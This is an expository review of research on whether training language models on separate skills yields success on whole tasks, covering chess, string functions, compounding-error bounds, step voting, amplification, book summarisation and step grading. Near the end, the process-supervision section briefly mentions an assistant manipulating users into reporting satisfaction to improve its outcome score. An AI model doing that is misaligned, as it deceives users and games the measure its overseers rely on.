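Chess was a more extreme case. Players usually record a position in a compact notation that uses letters for pieces and digits for runs of empty squares in each row. The row "3Pn3" has three empty squares, a white pawn, a black knight and three more empty squares. When asked to update a position after a move, Qwen3-8B scored 47 per cent if the board was a grid of characters and 4 per cent if it was in the compact notation. Kim, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation*, therefore taught the model to convert the notation to a grid, make the move there, and convert the result back.

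After fine-tuning on complete examples of the detour, the model got 91 per cent of the final positions exactly right. Kim and colleagues also trained models on the three components as separate exercises, without showing them the sequence. These models got between 0.3 and 0.4 per cent right. Using the same chess positions for the different components made no difference.

The models' errors were substantial. When Kim and colleagues scored each of the eight rows separately, the models trained on components got about 64 per cent right. Returning the original position unchanged would have scored at least 75 per cent, because a chess move changes at most two rows. Each training exercise had ended after one stage, so the models had never had to start the next. In a related experiment, a model that had practised updating positions in each format separately scored 1.6 per cent on the detour. When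 Kim and colleagues added 50,000 examples of the complete sequence to the training, the score rose to 92 per cent.

The chess models learned by fine-tuning alone, so reinforcement learning on the components might have worked better. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, 2025) tested this with functions that transform strings of characters, for example by reversing them or filtering out some characters. They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each of 25 functions does, giving them meaningless names such as "func_16". After that the model saw only the names, so to work out func_15(func_16(x)) it had to recall both functions and apply func_15 to the output of func_16.

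Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on single functions to about 90 per cent. If errors on the two functions were independent, a model this accurate should get pairs right 81 per cent of the time:

0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Its actual score on pairs stayed below 25 per cent, and it got almost nothing right with three or more. Combining must therefore have caused most of the failures on pairs. *OMEGA* (2025) reports similar results in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on two separate skills often brought accuracy on each above 69 per cent, but in almost all cases the models failed when a problem required both. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this training gave the models no incentive to combine skills.

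Reinforcement learning on pairs had a much larger effect, raising accuracy on new pairs to 64 per cent. The model also improved on longer combinations it had never practised, from 5 to about 30 per cent with three functions and from 1 to 15 per cent with four. The test problems used functions that had not appeared in any practised pair, so the model can't have memorised the combinations.

The improvement also transferred to Countdown, a different task in which a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills, but had practised combining skills only with string functions, scored 35 per cent on Countdown problems of the third difficulty level. The evidence that time-sharing transfers like this in people is mixed.

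Training on whole tasks also changed the kind of mistakes the models made. Before this training, Yuan and colleagues' model often ignored one of the functions or combined them incorrectly. Afterwards, 55 per cent of its failures were mistakes about what a single function does. Cheng and colleagues' model at first tended to go wrong early, when it had to use a fact from the prompt. After reinforcement learning on composite questions, 70 per cent of its remaining errors were failures of memory, usually near the end. Further training on the parts may become useful again once a model can combine them.

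### Imitation and reward

The chess model learned the complete detour by imitating examples, but imitation worked badly for the string functions. Yuan and colleagues let a model attempt the same pairs, then fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions (rejection fine-tuning). The model scored 15 per cent on new pairs and never more than 2.6 per cent with three functions. The string test involved more that was new, because the model had to combine functions it had not seen combined, while the chess model carried out one fixed sequence on new positions.

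He and colleagues got a result between these two. They fine-tuned a model on step-by-step solutions to compound tasks, and it did well on problems of the length it had trained on but much worse on longer ones. Performance dropped less with reinforcement learning. Both methods give a model practice on whole tasks, but rewarding its attempts seems to teach something that carries over to a wider range of them.

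Researchers disagree about what reinforcement learning adds. It might create a new skill, or it might make a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already produce. One test is to give a model from before reinforcement learning many attempts at each question and count a success if any of them is right. Cheng and colleagues allowed up to 512 attempts. The model fine-tuned on parts still did not catch up with the version that also received reinforcement learning on wholes, which suggests that reinforcement learning had taught that version something new. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on wholes caught up with its own reinforcement-trained version by 32 attempts.

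*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar gap in a model that had learned single rules for rewriting symbols. When rewarded only for correct final answers, the model first applied the single rules more reliably, then began to compress several of them into one step. Taatgen and Lee's model of human learning merges rules in much the same way.

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, came to a more cautious view. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B a form of arithmetic with only 11 numbers. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The first kind is easiest to solve by working forwards and the second by working backwards. A model fine-tuned on both strategies used them at random and got about 80 per cent of short problems right.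 Reinforcement learning on longer problems brought it to at least 95 per cent, mainly because it learned to match the strategy to the problem. Models that knew only one strategy did not discover the other, and levelled off at about 60 per cent with the forward strategy and about 50 per cent with the backward one.

The experiment isolates one part of doing a whole task, which is choosing what to do. The model knew both strategies but did not use them well, and it learned to choose between them through practice with a reward for the final answer. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat better chaining of steps as an improvement to a pattern the model already had, not as a new ability. Their model had already seen examples that chained two to five steps during fine-tuning, before reinforcement learning began. The case for a new skill is stronger for Yuan and colleagues' model, which had learned only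 single functions by that point. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) returned to the string functions and varied the data in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It attributes the ability to combine functions to fine-tuning on examples that combine them, together with reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning on whole tasks also depends on skill at the parts, because a model that never solves a composite problem never gets a reward to learn from. It needs to be good enough at the parts to succeed occasionally by luck.

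Some ways of combining the same skills remain harder than others. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, followed models as they learned Countdown by reinforcement learning. The models mastered balanced expressions such as (8 − 3) × (6 − 2) before deeply nested ones. Among equally nested expressions, they continued to have trouble with those nested on the right, such as 8 − (3 × (6 − 2)). Both examples require the same component skills, subtraction and multiplication. Nesting on the right may be harder because a model writes from left to right, so it has to write the 8 before it has worked out what to subtract.

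### Interference between skills

People who practise a task on its own can form habits that get in the way later. Language models show something similar when they learn from examples in a prompt, which doesn't change their parameters. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on nine tasks that each combine two simple ones. In one task, an asterisk before two words means "give the opposites" and a hash after them means "swap them", so "Eager Proud" with both symbols becomes "Humble Listless".

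More examples of the combined task helped, but more examples of the simple tasks usually made the models worse at the combination. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of examples for each simple task from 2 to 30, Llama-13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5 per cent. The models often carried out only one of the two operations, and seemed to match the question to whichever kind of example was common in the prompt. In a prompt with 5 combined examples, increasing the examples of each simple task from 2 to 30 reduces the share that show the right procedure from 5 out of 9 to 5 out of 65.

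Worked solutions with intermediate steps did not reliably solve the problem, because the models could attach a skill to the wrong step. Liu and colleagues got better results by rewriting each simple example as a combined example with the missing steps marked, which showed the models where each skill belonged in the sequence. A trainer who supplies isolated exercises might get some of the same benefit by showing which stage of the whole task each exercise comes from.

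Training that changes a model's parameters caused less interference in these experiments. When Kim and colleagues trained a model to update chess positions in both formats, accuracy rose from 61 to 74 per cent in the compact notation and fell from 93 to 91 per cent on the grid. Adding the complete detour and practice in converting between formats raised accuracy to 86 per cent in the compact notation and 95 per cent on the grid. So learning one skill mostly improved the others, and practice on the whole sequence also improved the parts.

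Kim and colleagues also combined part and whole practice on a harder task, choosing the best move. Qwen3-14B found it 20.6 per cent of the time after training on 100,000 examples in the grid format. Adding exercises in updating positions and naming legal moves raised this to 22.6 per cent, while tripling the number of best-move examples instead raised it to 22.2 per cent. Adding part practice to whole practice was therefore about as useful as adding more whole practice. The one clear case of harm involved Olmo-3-7B. Training on the same exercises in the compact notation improved its choice of moves in that notation but reduced its accuracy on the grid from 15 to 8 per cent.

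Cheng and colleagues examined their models' internal activity for signs that the skills had become entangled. After training on the parts, questions that relied on memory and questions that relied on the prompt had shifted this activity in different directions. After training on wholes, the activity for both kinds of question stayed close together. They suspect that keeping the two skills distinct made them easier to recombine later. The evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from a two-dimensional summary of much more complicated activity and nobody altered that activity to test its effect.

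### Larger models

If larger models can combine skills without being trained to, the problem with supervising parts separately might disappear as models grow. The best figures on this come from *Composition-RL* (2026), which joins existing mathematics problems so that the model needs the answer to one problem to solve the next. One set of models was trained with reinforcement learning on ordinary problems, and another was also trained on joined pairs. Both sets were then tested on chains of three problems, which neither had been trained on. The scores are averages over eight attempts.

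| Model size | Ordinary problems | With joined pairs | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% | 29.1 |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% | 27.3 |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% | 10.3 |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% | 19.9 |

Size helped up to a point. The 14-billion-parameter model did as well without joined problems as the 4-billion-parameter model did with them. But the 30-billion-parameter model did worse than the 14-billion-parameter one both with and without joined problems, so something besides size must also matter. Every model improved with practice on joined problems. The experiment is a weak test of the question because ordinary mathematics problems already require several steps, so none of these models trained only on isolated skills.

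The experiments that isolated the parts cover a narrower range of model sizes. Cheng and colleagues repeated theirs with models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters and found the same pattern at every size. At 3 billion, starting with the parts still gave an advantage of about 13 points on new relations. He and colleagues tested models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, and Yuan and colleagues tested one model of 8 billion. In Liu and colleagues' experiments with prompts, extra examples of the simple tasks usually hurt performance even in much larger models, though several of those models date from 2023.

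Some theoretical and experimental work supports expecting more from scale. He and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Redhardt, Akram and Schug, which found that larger models and more data can lead to success on new combinations if the training covers enough of the possible ones. They also cite work by Chang and colleagues in which broad coverage was not always enough. The models in both studies trained on some combinations, so neither result suggests that size can fully replace practice on whole tasks.

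It would be hard to run the same experiments on the strongest commercial models. Their training data include an enormous number of complete tasks, so if such a model repaired a program, researchers could not tell whether it had combined separate skills or had already practised similar repairs. To rule out such practice, Yuan and colleagues used nonsense function names, and Cheng and colleagues used invented people. Because of this control, the clearest evidence comes from short, artificial tasks with answers that a program can check.

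## Why does accuracy on the parts not guarantee accuracy on the whole?

Even a model that joins its skills perfectly will fail at long tasks if it sometimes gets a step wrong. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of completing the task is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

By the same arithmetic, small improvements in accuracy on each step greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is ln 0.5 divided by the natural logarithm of its accuracy on one step. Raising that accuracy from 99 to 99.9 per cent, which a test of single steps would show as a gain of less than one percentage point, increases the length from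 69 steps to 693.

The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that mistakes are independent and that the model never corrects one. Sinha and colleagues tested real models on a very easy task. They gave each model a list that paired common words with numbers, showed it one word per turn, and asked it to keep a running total. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of about 95.5 per cent per turn would produce that result, so accuracy on the first turn overstated accuracy on later ones.

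Sinha and colleagues also planted wrong totals in the record of earlier turns, and found that models made more mistakes after seeing mistakes of their own. Models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Earlier mistakes can't explain the failures within 15 turns, though, because a run counted as failed from its first mistake. Smaller models also became less accurate late in long conversations that contained no mistakes, and this drop in accuracy can cause a first mistake.

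### What the part tests leave out

The steps of a task usually differ in difficulty, and the tests of the parts may contain few of the hard ones. He and colleagues derived a limit on how much damage this can do:

P(whole task fails) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the model's average error rate on the parts, and C is the coverage factor, which compares the situations in the part exercises with those in the whole task. A "situation" is the set of steps that could come next, each with its input. If a model has to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3] and then delete the number at position 0, its situation at the second step is "delete position 0 from [1, 2, 4, 3]", which could also be an exercise on its own.

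For a task with T steps, the coverage factor is the largest value, over all situations c, of:

[μ₁(c) + μ₂(c) + … + μ_T(c)] ÷ q(c)

μₜ(c) is the probability that the model faces situation c at step t, given that it has made no mistake so far. The sum over steps is roughly the number of times c comes up in a correct run. q(c) is the share of part exercises that consist of c. The coverage factor C is large when some situation is common in the whole task but rare in the exercises, so a high value means poor coverage.

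Every failed task contains a first mistake, so the probability of failure is at most the sum, over all steps, of the probability of making the first mistake at that step. This sum weights each situation by how often it comes up in a run that has been correct so far, while ε weights it by its share of the exercises. The first weight is never more than C times the second, so the probability of failure is at most C × ε.

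Unlike the simple formula for compounding, the bound allows steps to have different error rates, but it needs two substantial assumptions. The first is that the model is as likely to go wrong on a step within the whole task as on the same step alone. He and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption makes the bound optimistic, and it was false for the smaller models that got worse in long, error-free conversations. The second is that the exercises include every situation that can arise in a correct run. As a technical condition, the bound also requires that the earlier history not affect the model's chance of a mistake once the current state is known.

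C is at least T if the model has some chance of reaching every step without a mistake. The two are equal only if the exercises contain each situation in the same proportion as the whole task does.

An invented example shows what a poor mix can hide. A task has ten steps, of which seven are ordinary and three require a switch from one skill to another. For simplicity, treat all the ordinary steps as one situation and all the switches as another. The model never errs on ordinary steps, but gets 20 per cent of switches wrong, independently of one another. Switches make up only 1 per cent of the part tests, so its error rate on the parts is:

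0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002

It scores 99.8 per cent. But to complete the whole task it must get three switches right, and the probability that it fails is:

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49

The ratio in the coverage factor is 7 ÷ 0.99, or about 7, for ordinary steps and 3 ÷ 0.01, or 300, for switches. C is the larger of these, so the bound on failure is 300 × 0.002, or 60 per cent. This bound exceeds the true figure because adding up the three risks counts a task more than once if the model would get more than one switch wrong.

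Now suppose that switches make up 30 per cent of the part tests, as they do of the whole task:

| | Switches are 1% of part tests | Switches are 30% of part tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Score on the parts | 99.8% | 94% |
| Coverage factor | 300 | 10 |
| Bound on whole-task failure | 60% | 60% |
| Actual whole-task failure | 49% | 49% |

Both columns show the same model, with the same record on whole tasks, but the better mix of tests reveals its weakness. With the poor mix, an evaluator who ran 1,000 part tests would see about two errors and might reasonably ignore them. A different model that erred on 0.2 per cent of every kind of step would get the same score but fail only 2 per cent of whole tasks.

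The example resembles what happened to the models trained on single operations, which did worse the more often a problem switched between insertion and deletion. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) makes a related argument that the reliability of long texts depends on a few key decisions rather than the total number of words. That argument rests on a descriptive model that nobody has yet fitted to data.

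As with backward transfer, choosing the right mix requires examples of the whole task done well.

### Choices that no part contains

The trainer in this example can fix the coverage by adding more switches, because a switch can be an exercise on its own. Some situations can't be separate exercises, such as when a task branches and several steps may be ready at the same time. A model building a segment tree, for instance, has two halves of a list to summarise and can begin with either. He et al. accept any ready step as long as the model carries it out correctly. Even so, the model has to pick one half, remember the other, and finish both before merging them.

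An isolated exercise contains only one step, so whoever wrote it has already chosen which step to take. However many of these exercises the trainer adds, q(c) stays at zero for any situation c that offers a choice between two different steps. This violates the assumption that the exercises include every situation, so the bound no longer applies, and a model could be perfect on every part and still fail every whole task. Exercises with two steps ready to take would cover the missing situations, but they are already small whole tasks.

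The merge itself is less of a problem because it combines two finished summaries into one, which a trainer can set as an exercise. The exercises may still cover too few kinds of summary if they use only summaries of short lists, but more varied exercises would improve coverage.

Outside such puzzles, the choice often matters more than the framework allows. In the repair to the online shop's order page, a learner could edit the shared function at once or first look up what else uses it, but only the second leads to a sound repair. A learner that can carry out every option may still choose badly, like the model that could use two strategies for arithmetic problems but picked between them at random.

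### Inferring skill at the parts from success at the whole

Accuracy on whole tasks is firmer evidence of accuracy on the parts than the reverse. Suppose that a wrong first step always ruins the task. A model that fails 5 per cent of whole tasks can then get at most 5 per cent of first steps wrong, whether the task has ten steps or a thousand. He and colleagues suggest that this explains why practice on compound tasks also made their models good at single operations.

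This reasoning assumes that the task has only one possible first step and that a mistake there cannot be repaired. Extending it to a separate test of the parts also requires that the model perform equally well in both settings and that the test contain only situations that occur as first steps. The limit on part error depends on how common each kind of step is in the two settings. If one kind makes up 10 per cent of the part test but only 2 per cent of first steps, and no other kind is as under-represented among first steps, the limit is five times the whole-task failure rate. A 5 per cent failure rate on the whole task would therefore give a limit of 25 per cent.

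In the ten-step example, the first step can't be a switch, so the argument as it stands gives no guarantee about switches. It extends to later steps if every mistake makes the whole task fail. In that case, at most 5 per cent of the runs that reach a given step without a mistake can go wrong there, because otherwise the model would fail more than 5 per cent of whole tasks. But the trace errors in mathematics problems show that a model can make a mistake and still reach the right final answer, and a score for final answers misses those mistakes.

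### What a worst-case bound does not predict

The bound is an upper limit on how often a model fails at the whole task, and the actual failure rate may be much lower. For a 100-step task with exercises in exactly the right proportions, C is 100. If the model has an error rate of 1 per cent on the parts, the bound is 100 per cent, so it doesn't exclude any failure rate.

He et al. describe a task in which a model inserts the numbers from 1 to T into an empty list, in order. Their hypothetical model gets every insertion right except the last, so with T at 100 it scores 99 per cent on the parts but never completes the task. A model with the same average score on the parts could complete far more tasks if its mistakes were distributed differently. If they were independent and equally likely at every step, it would complete 37 per cent of tasks. If it got every step wrong in one task out of every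 hundred and made no mistakes in the others, it would complete 99 per cent.

The bound also takes an error rate as given, so it does not predict what a model will learn from practice on the parts. It is consistent with the experiments in which such practice transferred badly, but it would also have been consistent with good transfer. Researchers could test the explanation more strictly by measuring the coverage factor for several sets of exercises and checking whether the sets with higher values led to more failures.

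Simple compounding also does not reliably predict how success falls as tasks get longer. Ord had suggested that AI agents fail at a constant rate throughout a task, but withdrew the suggestion in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. Ord did so after Gus Hamilton analysed data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. Hamilton found that, for every model, the risk of failure per minute of work declined as the task went on.

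The difference is large for tasks much shorter or longer than those an agent completes half the time. At twice the length of those tasks, a constant rate predicts 25 per cent success, while the declining rate that Hamilton typically found predicts about 35 per cent. At a tenth of their length, a constant rate predicts 93 per cent and a declining one 84 per cent. An evaluator who assumed a constant rate would therefore be too confident about short tasks.

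*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) seems to find the opposite. Across long runs on artificial tasks, accuracy per step fell from 58 per cent in the first third to 44 per cent in the last. But Mittal kept measuring after the first mistake, whereas Hamilton's rate describes agents that have not yet failed, so both results could be right. Most of Mittal's models were also small or old. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". In one experiment it covers, agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. They made a profit in most runs, but in some they went badly wrong and rarely recovered, which is unlike a steady build-up of small errors.

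### A million steps without an error

A system can also catch mistakes before they spread. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that got one move in a thousand wrong would make about a thousand mistakes.

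Meyerson and colleagues made a separate call to a fairly small model, gpt-4.1-mini, for every move. Each call supplied the position, the previous move and a strategy, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. The system repeated the call until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It threw away answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning. The system solved the puzzle without error.

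If the model gives the right answer with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with it, the right answer wins the vote with probability:

p³ ÷ [p³ + (1 − p)³]

With p at 0.999, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion steps, so the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 0.1 per cent. This shows that accuracy on the parts can be enough, but several features of the puzzle helped:

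- The strategy was in every prompt and determined every move. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move with another disk. The model never had to plan or choose between options.
- The position and the previous move contained everything the model needed. No fact elsewhere could make a correct-looking move wrong, as the shipping module did in the software repair.
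- The steps were much alike, and the error rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew. A random sample of steps therefore gave a good estimate of performance on the rest.
- Each step had one right answer in a fixed format, so a program could count identical votes.
- The right answer was more likely than any wrong one, and mistakes seldom recurred on the same step. In two runs over 10,000 sampled steps, the model got no step wrong both times.

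One step still took 18 votes. Some answers contained the same illegal move, which came from misreading the bottom disk on a peg as the top one. They counted as separate candidates because they gave the resulting position in different ways.

The system solved the puzzle without the model learning to solve it as a whole. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish executing a plan from having the insight to devise one, and with the puzzle they tested only execution. They leave open whether some important problems cannot be split into steps this small. In a preliminary experiment, models also had to work out how to split up multiplication problems. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers.

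Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried single steps with voting on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of checkers have to swap places by sliding and jumping. Most of the helpful features were still present, since the prompt gave the strategy, the position contained all the necessary information, and a program could compare the answers. The puzzle is also far shorter, with 195 moves for 13 checkers on each side. But the steps were not equally hard. On most of them o4-mini rarely made a mistake, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, usually because it miscounted a long row of identical checkers.

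Voting makes a step less accurate when the model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.4 and a single wrong answer has 0.6. If voting continues until one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins only 23 per cent of the time. With a ten-vote lead, it wins less than 2 per cent of the time. A model that always gets one step of a 195-step task wrong and the other 194 right would score 99.5 per cent on the parts but fail the whole task every time.

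Pushkin and Abbé got better results by showing the model more of the task. When votes on a step were split, the model predicted the next eight moves instead of one, starting from the current position and from the one before it. The system then combined the predictions for the disputed step.

| Checkers on each side | Moves | Single steps with voting | With eight-move lookahead |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
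| 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |

With lookahead, the model did better on 13 checkers than on 12, which suggests that a few hard steps were a bigger obstacle than the length of the puzzle. The hard steps differed from model to model, so votes from several models might have helped. At 13 checkers, lookahead required nearly five times as much generated text as voting on single steps.

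## What happened when people trained AI systems by supervising parts?

The systems that solved the Towers of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping used language models without further training. Three earlier lines of research, on puzzles, summaries of whole books and mathematics problems, trained models using judgements of parts or answers built from parts. In all three, the researchers had some way of scoring the whole task.

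### Puzzles with a known way to split them

Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five puzzles. In one, the learner X sees a rule that rearranges 64 items and has to say where an item ends up after the rule is applied up to 63 times. The others include finding the shortest route through a network and working out the value of a variable from a long chain of definitions.

The hand-written program that takes the place of the human expert splits the first puzzle by halving the number of applications. If σ is the rule, then:

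σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

To find where item 7 ends up after 20 applications, the program queries X for where it ends up after 10. If X returns 31, the program queries X for where item 31 ends up after another 10 and returns the result. For an odd number of applications, it also looks up where the rule sends the last item X returned. It can handle two or three applications with lookups alone.

At first X answers at random, so the program's answers to hard questions are useless. But X can copy the program's answers for 2 and 3 applications. Once X gets these right, the program starts to get 4 to 7 applications right, and X learns to give those answers directly. The same then happens for 8 to 15 applications, 16 to 31, and 32 to 63. Meanwhile, a second model learns to imitate how the program splits questions, so training rarely needs the program itself.

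The shortest-route puzzle has no such neat formula. The program gets two candidates for the first stop on the route, one from X and the other either from X again or by picking a neighbouring point at random. It checks that both are next to the starting point, uses X to estimate how far each is from the destination, and keeps the one with the shorter estimate. The program looks at only a few connections at a time, but choosing the better of two guesses is enough to give X a training signal.

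X practised complete questions and learned from the assembled answers, which nobody scored during training. Christiano and colleagues then tested X on new puzzles with known solutions and compared it with a model trained on correct answers. X learned all five puzzles, at worst somewhat more slowly than the other model, and needed about twice as much computation per question. The other model required tens of millions of correct answers, while the program had to split only 6,000 to 24,000 questions, depending on the puzzle. A human expert could conceivably split that many questions, but could not supply tens of millions of answers.

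Errors could have built up from one level to the next, since each answer depends on two answers from the level below. If X got 1 per cent of the easiest questions wrong, and each new level doubled the error rate and added another 1 per cent for imperfect copying, the error rates over the five levels would be 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 per cent. In the experiment, accuracy fell only slightly between levels. Training mixed questions from every level, so X could keep improving at the easy ones while it learned the hard ones.

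Christiano and colleagues also chose the training questions so that X saw every sub-question reasonably often. They could do this because they knew in advance which sub-questions the program would generate, whereas nobody could list them all for the design of a transit system. The puzzles were also easier because the program's look-ups were always correct and its rules for combining answers left nothing out. For realistic tasks, Christiano and colleagues relied on an analogy with human organisations, which often do better than any individual member. They pointed out that copies of X can work one after another and have no office politics.

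### Summarising books from summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, applied the idea to summarising books, a task whose parts fit together less neatly. Their model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, could take in 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, while the books averaged over 100,000 words. A program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarised each passage, then summarised groups of 10 to 13 summaries, and repeated this until one summary remained, usually after three rounds of merging. For later passages, its input also included summaries of the earlier ones.

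People trained the model by writing example summaries and by choosing the better of two that the model had written. They checked each summary only against its immediate input, which in the merging rounds was a set of other summaries, so they could approve a merged summary that faithfully repeated a mistake from one of them. Rewards did not pass between levels, so the summary of an early passage got no extra reward for including a detail that became important 200 pages later. This was close to isolated-part training, although the parts included merging summaries, and the model never practised summarizing a complete book directly.

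The task was split to save people's time. They took more than 12 hours to read a book and another hour to summarise it, over 50 times as long as they needed for one of the smaller tasks.

To test the model, Wu and colleagues paid people to read 40 popular books from 2020 that it had not seen. Two people read each book. Each wrote a summary and rated the model's summaries and the other person's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5 per cent of its summaries and a 5 for just over 15 per cent. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones. The ratings for whole books were well below those for any of the separate tasks, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors accumulating at each level.

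They also compared models that had practised different parts of the tree. One had practised only on the opening passages of books and the first merge above them, and another at every level, including the final merge. The two did about equally well on whole books. This is encouraging in one way, because a model that had learned to merge summaries of passages could also merge summaries of summaries. Similarly, the model that practised pairs of string functions got better at combining three or four.

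The result is also puzzling, because practice at the upper levels brought no visible benefit. The last of the largest models to train on the full tree was noticeably worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues offered several possible reasons. They had done little tuning of the largest models. The summaries that reached the upper levels were often confused, and people agreed less about which of two merged summaries was better when the input made little sense. Only about a third of the practice tasks were passages, although passages make up most of the work in summarising a book. They also could not rule out a bug in the training code. The result is weak evidence about the value of practising the whole task, because it has so many possible causes and because even the full-tree model practised only one merge at a time.

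In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for a character's hand. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal, but the rest of the chapter makes clear that it is an invitation to dance. More training on short passages wouldn't reliably prevent this mistake, because the passage doesn't contain the information needed to interpret the request correctly.

Wu and colleagues describe a second way to lose information. A novel may build up love or resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor to mention in a chapter summary. The book summary can then miss the main theme even though every chapter summary is reasonable. A detail in a mystery novel may also look unimportant until the ending explains it.

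Raters' most common complaint was that the model mixed up characters. It also left out essential points. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned the presidency. Many summaries read like lists of events, gave too much space to the beginning of the book, or lost track during flashbacks. The model did better on non-fiction, and all six non-fiction books were among the 11 with the highest average ratings. Six books are weak evidence, but the rule Naylor and Briggs proposed would predict this difference if the chapters of non-fiction books depend less on one another.

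A small side experiment suggests that some of the loss was avoidable. Wu and colleagues took 100 questions about books and film scripts and gave the model, at every step, the question that the final summary had to answer. They judged that 29 of the final summaries contained the right answer, compared with 10 when the model was not given the question. The pieces were as short as before, but the model could use the question to select what was relevant in them.

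Later work has kept the method but changed the text given to the model when it merges summaries. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025) cites two studies from 2024 in which even the strongest language models could not produce faithful summaries by merging summaries of parts. In the paper's own experiments, adding relevant passages of the original text to the merging steps made summaries by Llama 3.1 models more faithful and better overall. Wu and colleagues had considered a similar idea, letting the judge or the model consult the book whenever the summaries were confusing, but their models could not take in enough text at once.

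### Grading the steps of a solution

Process supervision, which grades each step of a complete attempt, most resembles variable-priority training, in which people play the whole game while shifting their emphasis between its components. A model that writes a full solution still practises choosing a method, ordering the steps and carrying results from one to the next, while the grades focus its learning on one step. The resemblance is loose, because a trainer plans which component to emphasise, whereas step grading puts the emphasis wherever the first mistake occurs.

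Uesato and colleagues compared several ways of training a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. In the version that relied most on outcomes, the model started from five worked examples, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and trained on those that reached the right answer. Other versions imitated solutions written by people. The version that relied most on steps also began with imitation. The model then wrote 96 candidates for each next step, continued from the one a step grader picked as best, and trained on the resulting solution.

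In testing, each system produced 96 solutions per problem and selected one, either by majority vote or with a grader's help.

| Training | Selection | Wrong final answers | Wrong step despite right answer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome grader | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation | Outcome grader | 14.8% | 4.4% |
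| Imitation | Step grader | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from outcome grader | Outcome grader | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from step grader | Step grader | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The models in the first two rows gave wrong answers at nearly the same rate, but the one that learned from final answers made far more mistakes in the steps leading to right answers. In one solution, it correctly worked out how many face masks somebody uses in two days, but wrote that the person "goes out 6 face masks every day".

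The last two rows are more surprising, because a grader trained only on outcomes was about as useful as one trained on steps. Uesato and colleagues found that the outcome grader agreed with 85 per cent of the human labels for steps, but with only 77 per cent of the outcome labels it was trained on. Recognising a bad step was probably easier for the grader than working out the answer.

Uesato and colleagues warn against expecting the same result outside mathematics. A wrong step in a word problem seldom leads to the right answer, so a right answer is good evidence that the steps were right. In other tasks, a bad step can improve the outcome, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied. The figures for wrong steps are also too imprecise to rank the systems in the last few rows. They come from 200 solutions per system, and the 3.4 per cent could be anything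 from 0 to 6.8 per cent, depending on whether one or both raters had to object.

Uesato and colleagues also let the systems decline problems when the grader had little confidence in the solution. By declining 30 per cent of problems, a model trained by imitation and paired with a step grader reduced its rate of wrong answers from 14.1 to 2.7 per cent, roughly a fivefold improvement. The model trained on final answers improved only threefold. An overseer's verdict may therefore be more dependable when the steps in the work are correct. But on elementary algebra from MATH, a harder collection of problems, every system got between 60 and 70 per cent wrong, and the type of supervision made no noticeable difference.

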